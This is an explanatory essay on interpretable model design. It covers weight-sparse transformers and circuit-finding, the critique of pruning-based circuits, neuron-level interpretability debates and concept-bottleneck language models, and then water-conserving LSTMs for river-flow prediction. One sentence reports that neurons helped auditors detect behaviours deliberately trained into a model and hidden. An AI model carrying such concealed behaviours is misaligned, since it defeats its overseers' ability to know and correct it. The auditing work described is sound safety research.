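Each training step starts with a normal update from AdamW, a standard optimiser that changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100% and usually falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models the target is about 1 in 1,000.

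A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still calculates an update for every weight. If an update makes a zeroed weight larger than the smallest nonzero weight, the program keeps the larger one and sets the other to zero.

This is a hard constraint on the number of nonzero weights, not a penalty on their size, so it does not shrink the remaining weights as the lasso does. Gao and colleagues also tried a soft version, which penalises an approximation of the number of nonzero weights, and found that it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

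The models also limit activations, though less strictly than weights. At many points in each layer, only the largest quarter of the values pass through and the rest become zero. Gao and colleagues made one exception to sparsity, a full table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

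Even at this sparsity, a model has too many connections to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In another, it must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

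A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer takes in or adds to one of the model's main channels. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron with one input channel and one output channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers put a switch on every node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the prompt. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser substitutes a smooth curve when it calculates gradients.

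The search returns the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each model and task, while a tuning program improved the search settings.

The clearest circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. It works in two steps and has 12 nodes and 9 edges in total.

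In the first step, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two.

In the second step, an attention layer calculates a number called a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token so far. The larger the product of query and key, the more of that token's value the layer copies to the current token. In this circuit the query is always the same positive number, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that records the kind of mark. When the string is due to end, the layer therefore copies a positive or negative number from the opening mark, and this number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

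The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues think a person could trace this circuit without starting from a particular task.

The circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test because it implied a mistake that nobody had looked for. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 tokens average only 0.02. The model should therefore fail to predict the double bracket when a nested list is long, and it did fail, even with every node switched on. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests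 that they count brackets in much the same way.

That circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues had picked them because they looked simple.

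### Smaller circuits for more compute

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

The comparison holds the loss equal, so it measures the effect of the constraint as extra computation instead of higher error. Converting that computation into a difference in loss requires an assumption about how quickly dense models improve. If, for example, each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 10%, a dense model with 100 times the computation would have a 19% lower loss, and one with 1,000 times the computation would have a 27% lower loss. A developer who chose the sparse model would give up that improvement.

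Gao and colleagues also plotted loss against average circuit size for models of many sizes and sparsities. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the whole model larger with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss.

The second result holds even though the extra weights are all zeros, because a larger model offers more places to put the nonzero ones. Any pattern of connections in the smaller model is also possible in the larger one, so approximation error cannot rise. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes the model easier to trace.

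Gao and colleagues could not scale their sparse models far past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Training longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Circuit size is only one measure of how readable a model is. Gao and colleagues tested another by replacing each node's output with one of two values, as if the node could only be on or off. A node that still works after this change is easier to describe, because a reader can ignore how strongly it responds. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made nodes easier to reduce to two values, but it also made circuits larger. Tuning sparsity for the smallest circuits may therefore produce nodes that are harder to explain.

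### Why the hardware favours dense models

Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix that current chips can't take much advantage of zeros to run a sparse model faster than a dense one, even when the sparse model has 999 zeros for every nonzero weight.

Tensor Cores, the fastest circuits on a modern graphics processor, multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of that size holds about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros. The chip still has to load the zeros from memory and multiply by them.

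The processor also has general-purpose cores that can skip zeros, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100 chip, they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose cores more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also take advantage of zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles their speed.

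Custom hardware would narrow the gap but not close it. If nonzero weights can be anywhere, a chip needs extra wiring to send each one to the right arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units.

Training is also inefficient. Choosing which weights to keep requires calculating an update for every weight, including the zeros, by multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these made training worse. Some of the inefficiency comes from optimisation error that better methods could reduce, since many neurons in the sparse models stop activating during training. But Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

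They therefore also tried explaining an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of the dense model and back at every layer. In one test, they changed a single channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, then applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. This method would leave the dense model's accuracy intact, but a reader would have to trust the translation, as with any post-hoc explanation.

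### A circuit for a nonsense task

The figure of 16 depends on the search used to find the circuits. In February 2026, a researcher repeated the work on English stories and found a problem with that search. The basic result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some had smaller circuits on the third, which was predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

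The researcher then made up a nonsensical task. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and the altered version replaced these with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model trained on stories should have a mechanism for this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose correctly more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes.

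Pruning can find deletions whose side effects happen to produce the right answer, because switching off a node changes the input to everything that depends on it and there are so many combinations to choose from. A network with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10^87 different sets of 30.

The circuits for real tasks had similar faults. Some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. In one case, the full model attended strongly to the person's name, but the pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over the sentence and did the task another way.

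In another test, the model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. During pruning the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

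The researcher concluded that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training works. The replication may have worsened the problem by setting deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. Freezing them gave circuits of around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which may have been more faithful to the full model. Gao and colleagues had checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, and their successful prediction about long lists is further evidence that at least one circuit was real. But they acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, which requires a circuit to keep working when the deleted nodes take any value they normally have.

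The same search was used on dense and sparse models, so the ratio of 16 might hold with a better search. Finding out would require repeating the comparison with a search that rejects nonsense circuits.

Other methods for explaining networks have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several popular methods that also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as the nonsense task does.

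Even a circuit that passes such a test may not be the only one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, with 0% to 90% of the weights set to zero. A dense model and a 75% sparse one appeared to use the same circuit when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and broke ties by a fixed rule. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. For groups of connections, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

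Sheng and Fu also found that how much sparsity reduces accuracy can depend on the training data. The 75% sparse model remained accurate when trained on proofs in a single format. When they added proofs with longer names, more irrelevant premises and other layouts, average accuracy fell, especially in that model.

### Describing single weights

Researchers can test sparse training without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined one weight at a time to see whether a short description could capture when it matters.

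Researchers set a weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and collected the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each as a small computer program. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

To score a description, they removed the weight, restored it only where the description applied, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. They then restored it only where the description did not apply. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it in the described places reduces that rise to 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, which is 90% here.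 A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text it can cover excludes descriptions such as "always", which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything about the weight.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models: the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a description that passed.

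| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Under the stricter test, weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a usable description as those in the dense one. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed in the sparse models, while the dense models had hardly any such weights.

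The descriptions of most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some of these weights may have a role that the descriptions could not express, because the programs used as descriptions mostly checked one or two neighbouring tokens and could not test for conditions such as "inside an open string". Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models tested stayed the same. A passing description identifies when a weight matters but does not explain what the model does with it.

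Examining individual weights did reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would hide. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons in ordinary dense networks are much easier to understand than the theory of superposition implies. If so, a designer might get much of the benefit of sparse training without losing accuracy.

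In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now considers an early and influential example of superposition, which Cammarata helped find in an image model, to be a mistake. The network seemed to store its concept of a car among neurons for dogs so that it could be recovered later, but no later neuron used the combination. Cammarata also retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

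Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. Many apparent mixtures of jobs are extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls these claims a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks, and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak a response to include.

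Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model appears to mix unrelated concepts because it is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

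In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested how many neurons matter at a time. They used a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons at each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons that let another model distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

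A small percentage of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, although in one the number rose only 1.4-fold.

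These findings conflict less with sparse training than the titles suggest, because they concern neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues limited connections. A neuron in a dense model may have one clear function and still take input from thousands of channels through weights that nobody can describe individually, as the low scores for dense models in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test suggest. A reader would then know what the neuron detects but not how it does so, which is enough for some purposes. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons from ordinary models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and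 hidden.

Someone who only needs to detect a topic or spot a hidden behaviour has little reason to use a sparse model, which takes 100 times as much computation. Sparse models are easier to justify when a person has to check every step of a calculation, but so far they allow this only for simple tasks.

### Named concepts at eight billion weights

The company Guide Labs uses a different and much less demanding constraint, a version of the concept bottleneck for language models. Its paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), describes a module that breaks the model's internal activations down into concepts people can understand before the model predicts a token. Users can then see which concepts contributed to any word in the output.

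Guide Labs trained four families of models, each with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the loss was slightly higher with the module and that the gap stayed constant with scale.

The extra computation needed to close a constant gap in loss depends on whether the gap is a fixed percentage or a fixed amount. If each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by the same percentage, closing a fixed percentage gap always takes the same multiple of computation, while closing a fixed amount takes a larger multiple as models improve. For example, suppose that ten times the computation lowers the loss by 10% and that the module adds 0.03 to the loss. Making up the difference then takes about 24% more computation at a loss of 3.0 and about 38% more at a loss of 2.0. Both would be far smaller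 than the hundredfold increase for sparse weights.

The company's largest model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion weights. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, it scores higher on average than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two ordinary models from 2023, although its training took less computation. The paired models with and without the module are better evidence of how the module affects performance, because Steerling-8B also differs from those two models in its data and training methods.

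The loss in performance is small because the constraint is looser than in Barbiero and colleagues' story model, which could use only named concepts. In Steerling-8B, the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token on new text, and the rest comes from elsewhere. The layers before the module also remain dense, so a user can see that a concept contributed to a word but not how the model arrived at the concept.

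The concepts might also fail to mean what their labels suggest, as in image models with leakage. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The 84% share does not rule this out, because it measures how much of the prediction passes through the module, not whether each concept carries only its stated meaning. A more direct test would be to change one concept at a time, as a doctor can in Koh and colleagues' knee model, and check whether the text changes as the label implies.

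## River-flow models forced to conserve water

A conservation law limits what a model can do with a physical quantity, whereas the constraints in the previous sections limit which features, concepts or connections it can use. For rivers, the law is that water is neither created nor destroyed. Although this law is undisputed, forcing a model to obey it can reduce accuracy, because the water measurements the model learns from may not add up.

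### Predicting a river from the weather

A river gauge measures the water that leaves a catchment, the area of land that drains to the gauge. River-flow models predict each day's flow from the rain, snow, temperature and sunshine over the catchment. Hydrologists express both rain and flow in millimetres, as the depth of the water if it were spread evenly over the catchment, so they can compare the two directly.

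Predicting a river's flow takes more than one day's weather, because snow that falls in December may not reach the river until May. Traditional "conceptual" models therefore represent snow, soil water and groundwater as a few buckets, with equations for how fast each one drains. Hydrologists adjust the equations to fit a particular river.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a more general kind of memory, a set of numbers called cells that it carries from one day to the next. Each cell changes according to

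new value = f × old value + i × g,

where g is new information calculated from the day's weather and the network's previous output. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old value to keep and how much new information to add. A third gate controls how much each cell affects the prediction. None of these numbers is an amount of water. If f is 0.9, a cell that tracks the snowpack can lose a tenth of its value without any water reaching the river.

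### A network that accounts for every millimetre

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, changed the network so that each cell holds an amount of water. Rain and snow are the only inputs that add to the cells. Temperature, sunshine and the other inputs affect only the gates. Each day the network calculates

total = R × old cells + i × rain

outflow = o × total

new cells = (1 − o) × total.

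The input gate i divides the day's rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1. The matrix R moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so it cannot change the total. The output gate o releases a fraction of the water in each cell. At the end of any period, the water in the cells equals the starting amount plus all the rain minus everything released. This is a hard constraint, because it holds whatever values training gives to the gates.

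Most catchments also lose water that never reaches the gauge, mainly through evaporation. The network can send this water to a loss cell, whose outflow does not count towards the predicted river flow.

Suppose a network has a snow cell holding 20 mm, a soil cell holding 30 mm and an empty loss cell. On a day with 10 mm of precipitation, the input gate adds 5 mm to snow, 4 mm to soil and 1 mm to losses, and R moves 3 mm from soil to losses. The cells now hold 25, 31 and 4 mm, which add up to the original 50 mm plus the new 10 mm. If the output gate releases none of the snow, a fifth of the soil water and all of the losses, the predicted flow is the 6.2 mm from soil. The 4 mm of losses leaves the network without counting as flow, and 49.8 mm stays in storage.

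Hydrologists usually score predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)².

Hoedt and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM and one forced to conserve water on 447 US catchments. Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average flow. The median NSE was 0.763 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.744 for the water-conserving one, while the best of ten traditional models reached 0.676.

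The constrained model scores lower, but its cells are measured in millimetres. In one catchment, the sum of four cells had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the snowpack estimated by an established snow model, although the constrained model was trained without snow data.

Enforcing conservation did not reduce accuracy on every task. Hoedt and colleagues also trained both networks to add two marked numbers in lists of 100 numbers, a task in which the total is conserved exactly and the data contain no measurement error. When tested on lists of 1,000, the conserving network had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.727 for the ordinary one.

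### How a true law can conflict with the data

The conserving network can remove water but cannot create it. For example, the rain gauges in a catchment might record 1,000 mm over a year in which 1,050 mm runs off. The wind may have carried much of the snow past the gauges, so that 1,500 mm actually fell and 450 mm evaporated. Or a spring may bring in water from outside the catchment. A conserving network that starts the year with empty cells can release at most 1,000 mm, so its predictions fall at least 50 mm short even if it allows nothing for evaporation. An ordinary LSTM can learn to predict more water than the gauges record if the discrepancy follows a consistent pattern.

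If the rain gauges record too much, the network can still predict the river's flow correctly by sending the excess to the loss cell. Suppose they record 1,200 mm when only 1,000 mm fell, of which 400 mm evaporated and 600 mm ran off. The network can send 600 mm to the river and the other 600 mm to the loss cell. A reader who takes the loss cell for evaporation will then overestimate evaporation by 50%.

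When water is under-recorded, no network that conserves water can represent the relationship between recorded rain and recorded flow. This adds approximation error even though the conservation law is true.

The effect on the score may be small. If the predictions in the first example were too low by the same percentage every day but otherwise perfect, and the flow's standard deviation equalled its mean, NSE would fall only from 1 to about 0.995. NSE squares the errors, so a 30% shortfall would lower it to 0.82. Evaporation can also mask missing rain. Where half of the rain evaporates, gauges could miss nearly half of all the rain before the recorded yearly total fell below the river's flow.

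### Two rainfall records for the same catchments

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that errors of this kind might explain why neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models, which almost all conserve water. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 530 US catchments in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*. They used two rainfall products, Daymet and NLDAS, which give different rainfall amounts, so at least one must be wrong. They trained an ordinary LSTM and one forced to conserve water on all the catchments together, and calibrated the Sacramento conceptual model separately for each catchment.

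| Measure and rainfall product | LSTM | Conserving LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE, Daymet | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| Median NSE, NLDAS | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Mutual information measures how much a model's prediction reduces uncertainty about the observed flow.

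According to the paper's abstract, enforcing the water balance "does appear to harm the overall skill" of the models. The NSE figures give this little support, since the two networks' intervals overlap when the models use Daymet data and their medians are equal when they use NLDAS data. But overlapping intervals are only weak evidence against a difference here, because both networks predict flow in the same rivers and one could still be slightly but consistently better across them.

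Frame and colleagues also counted which network did better in each catchment. For this they used Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which is 1 for a perfect model and falls as the predictions depart from the observations in timing, average or variability:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²],

where r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, β is the ratio of their means and γ is the ratio of their standard deviations. With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 catchments and the conserving one in 208. If each catchment were a separate coin toss, chance would produce so uneven a split less than once in 100,000 tries. Neighbouring catchments share their weather, so the real evidence is weaker than that, but it still points to a small loss. With NLDAS, the conserving network did better in 282 catchments and the ordinary one in 249, a difference that could easily be chance.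 The harm is therefore slight, and on this measure it appears with only one of the two products.

The conserving network's lower scores with Daymet are somewhat unexpected, because Daymet probably overstates the rain and a loss cell can absorb surplus water. Frame and colleagues infer the overstatement from the Sacramento model, which predicted far too much water across the eastern United States with Daymet but not with NLDAS. A general shortage of water cannot explain the lower scores, since the conserving network's long-term totals with Daymet were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network's. Errors in the rainfall data might matter for single storms or particular regions. The cause could also be something other than the water balance, such as how the network handles unobserved losses. Frame and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the two networks as an upper bound on the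 error that conservation introduces.

Conservation explains little of the Sacramento model's deficit in NSE. Adding conservation to the LSTM accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 deficit with Daymet and none of the 0.07 deficit with NLDAS. By mutual information, it accounts for about two-fifths of the deficit with either product, although rounding makes that figure rough. Most of the deficit must come from the Sacramento model's other assumptions about how water moves. The Sacramento model did worse with Daymet than with NLDAS, but the ordinary LSTM did better, so it could extract useful information from Daymet's rainfall figures even though they were probably biased.

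A network may also learn an approximate water balance without being forced to. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) trained an unconstrained LSTM to simulate how runoff moves downstream. Over long periods, its predicted flows conserved water about as well as the flows recorded by gauges and those simulated by a physical model.

Frame and colleagues point out that long climate simulations need a strict water balance, not an approximate one, because small errors accumulate. A model that lost 0.1% of its water every year would lose almost a tenth of it in a century.

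### Floods larger than any in training

Forcing a model to conserve water might help most in extreme conditions, where the model has no similar examples to learn from. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 catchments in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained the models only on years whose highest flow was no larger than a five-year flood (one with a 20% chance of being exceeded in any year), then tested them on years with larger floods.

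The median NSE was 0.81 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.77 for the water-conserving one and 0.66 for the Sacramento model. The US National Water Model, a more detailed physical model, scored 0.67, although its calibration years had not excluded large floods. When the researchers split the data by date instead, the two networks scored within 0.01 of each other.

The conserving network underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 24%, and the ordinary LSTM by 17%. This surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected that the ordinary LSTM might "forget" part of an unusually large storm, whereas the conserving network would have to store or release the water. Rain gauges that miss part of the heaviest storms would produce a shortfall like this, but so would a network that releases stored water too slowly, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

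Hoedt and colleagues reported a smaller bias at high flows for the conserving network (−14.7%) than for the ordinary one (−15.7%). On that basis they called the conserving network the best available model for predicting floods. Frame and colleagues later found that the result depended on the test period. The conserving network's bias was slightly smaller in one period (−16.8% against −18.0%) and clearly larger in another (−13.1% against −7.2%). The earlier study also did not separate floods that resembled the training data from those that did not.

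Frame and colleagues argue that a constraint can improve a data-driven model only by helping optimisation. Their definition of optimisation includes restricting the search so that training finds a better solution. It therefore also covers reducing estimation error, which is the main benefit of a constraint when data are scarce.

### Catchments with only a few years of records

Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, trained a separate network for each of 531 US catchments and varied the number of years in the training data. They compared the networks with EXP-HYDRO, a conceptual model with one bucket for snow and another for the rest of the catchment. The table gives the median KGE on 15 later years.

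| Years of training data | LSTM | Conserving LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 15 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |

With one year of data, the more restricted the model, the better it predicted. With 15 years, the two networks predicted almost equally well, and the two-bucket model did worse than both. The restricted model in the sine example behaved the same way. The conserving network also depended less on the random starting values of its weights. With one year of data, the standard deviation of its KGE across ten training runs was typically 0.044, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary LSTM.

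The training settings may explain some of the gap at one year. Li and Zhao used the same learning rate for every amount of data, and they applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only to the ordinary LSTM. The ordinary LSTM might have scored higher with settings chosen for very small samples.

In another test, the models were trained on six of a catchment's driest years and tested on four of its wettest. The median KGE was 0.446 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.515 for the water-conserving LSTM and 0.590 for EXP-HYDRO. This result seems to contradict the flood study, which also tested models on wetter conditions than those in their training data.

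The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. Frame and colleagues trained one network on hundreds of catchments, whereas Li and Zhao trained a separate network for each catchment. The network in the 2023 study was trained on nine years of data from 531 catchments, almost 4,800 catchment-years in total, and a storm that is extreme for one river may be ordinary for another. A network trained on that much data should benefit less from being forced to conserve water. This would explain why the larger studies found no benefit, but not why conservation lowered accuracy in the flood test.

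### Letting the model add water

A designer can address unrecorded water by letting the model add some. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) proposed an extra gate for this purpose, which can move water into or out of storage. The model still accounts for all its water, but the amount that passes through this gate is set during training to whatever improves the fit.

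Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, compared strict and relaxed networks in a snowy mountain catchment in Colorado. The table gives the NSE at the catchment's outlet.

| Training data | LSTM | Strict conservation | Relaxed conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 532 catchments | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| This catchment only | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

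Conservation helped the networks trained on many catchments and hurt those trained on one, the opposite of what the larger studies suggest. One river is weak evidence against hundreds, and input length may explain part of the difference. The networks trained on many catchments received 365 days of weather for each prediction. Of those trained on this catchment alone, the LSTM received 180 days and the two conserving networks received 60. All of them started with empty cells. A strictly conserving network that receives only 60 days of weather cannot hold snow from December when it predicts the flow in June, whereas an ordinary LSTM could use the temperatures to detect that melting is under way.

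Wang and colleagues also built a version that divides the catchment into squares 4 km wide, to see where the model stored and added water. At the outlet, it scored 0.76 with strict conservation and 0.81 with the extra gate, though the two models again used different lengths of input (60 and 180 days). The gate mostly removed water in winter and put it back in May and June, when the snow melts. It was therefore making up for the model's failure to store snow more than it was representing water from an unrecorded source.

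The loss cell's outflow did not match its intended meaning either. It peaked around February and almost disappeared in summer, when evaporation from the mountains is highest. The model accounted for every millimetre of water, but a reader who took the label "losses" to mean evaporation would misunderstand where the water went. The concept scores in leaking image classifiers mislead readers in a similar way.

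*Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) reports the same pattern in catchments across the contiguous United States. Relaxing conservation mainly improved the timing and shape of the predicted flow, with smaller changes in its total. Many catchments, particularly snowy ones, gained water on most days, which again suggests that the gate was compensating for a missing snow store. Better scores after relaxing conservation therefore do not prove that the rainfall records understated rainfall.

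### Adding the missing processes

A designer can instead keep strict conservation and describe more of the ways water moves. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, began with a single store of soil water and added processes one at a time, such as a limit on how fast rain can soak in. Combining these with optional surface ponds and an optional drain at the bottom gave 20 designs, which they tested on 15 US catchments. They scored each design with a rescaled KGE, which is 0 for predicting the average flow and 1 for a perfect model.

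The simplest design had a median score of about 0.62 and the best single design about 0.77, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM. When Farmani and colleagues took the best design for each catchment, the median rose to 0.81, and the conserving models scored higher than the LSTM in 7 of the 15 catchments. That comparison overstates the conserving models' performance, because each reported score is the highest of 20 from the same test years. The LSTM could also have been stronger. It was trained on one catchment at a time, using only precipitation and an estimate of how much water the air could take up, whereas Frame and colleagues trained their networks on hundreds of catchments and more kinds of weather data.

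The drain's effect shows that a model's accuracy depends heavily on where it allows water to go. Averaged over the designs, adding the drain raised the median score by 0.16 in dry catchments and 0.38 in snowy ones, but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.08 in rainy ones. Without a drain, water can leave the store only as river flow or evaporation, and the model caps evaporation. In a dry catchment, any remaining surplus must then become river flow, the reverse of the shortage in the invented example.

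Farmani and colleagues suggest that in rainy catchments the drain removes water that should have reached the river. But training can keep the drain's gate almost shut, so a design with a drain can closely match the same design without one. The lower scores must therefore come mostly from estimation or optimisation error, not from approximation error.

Adding drains does not help when a model lacks a store it needs. In one snowy catchment, the best of the 20 designs scored 0.29 and the LSTM scored 0.69. None of the designs had a separate store for snow, whereas an LSTM can learn to represent snow in its memory.

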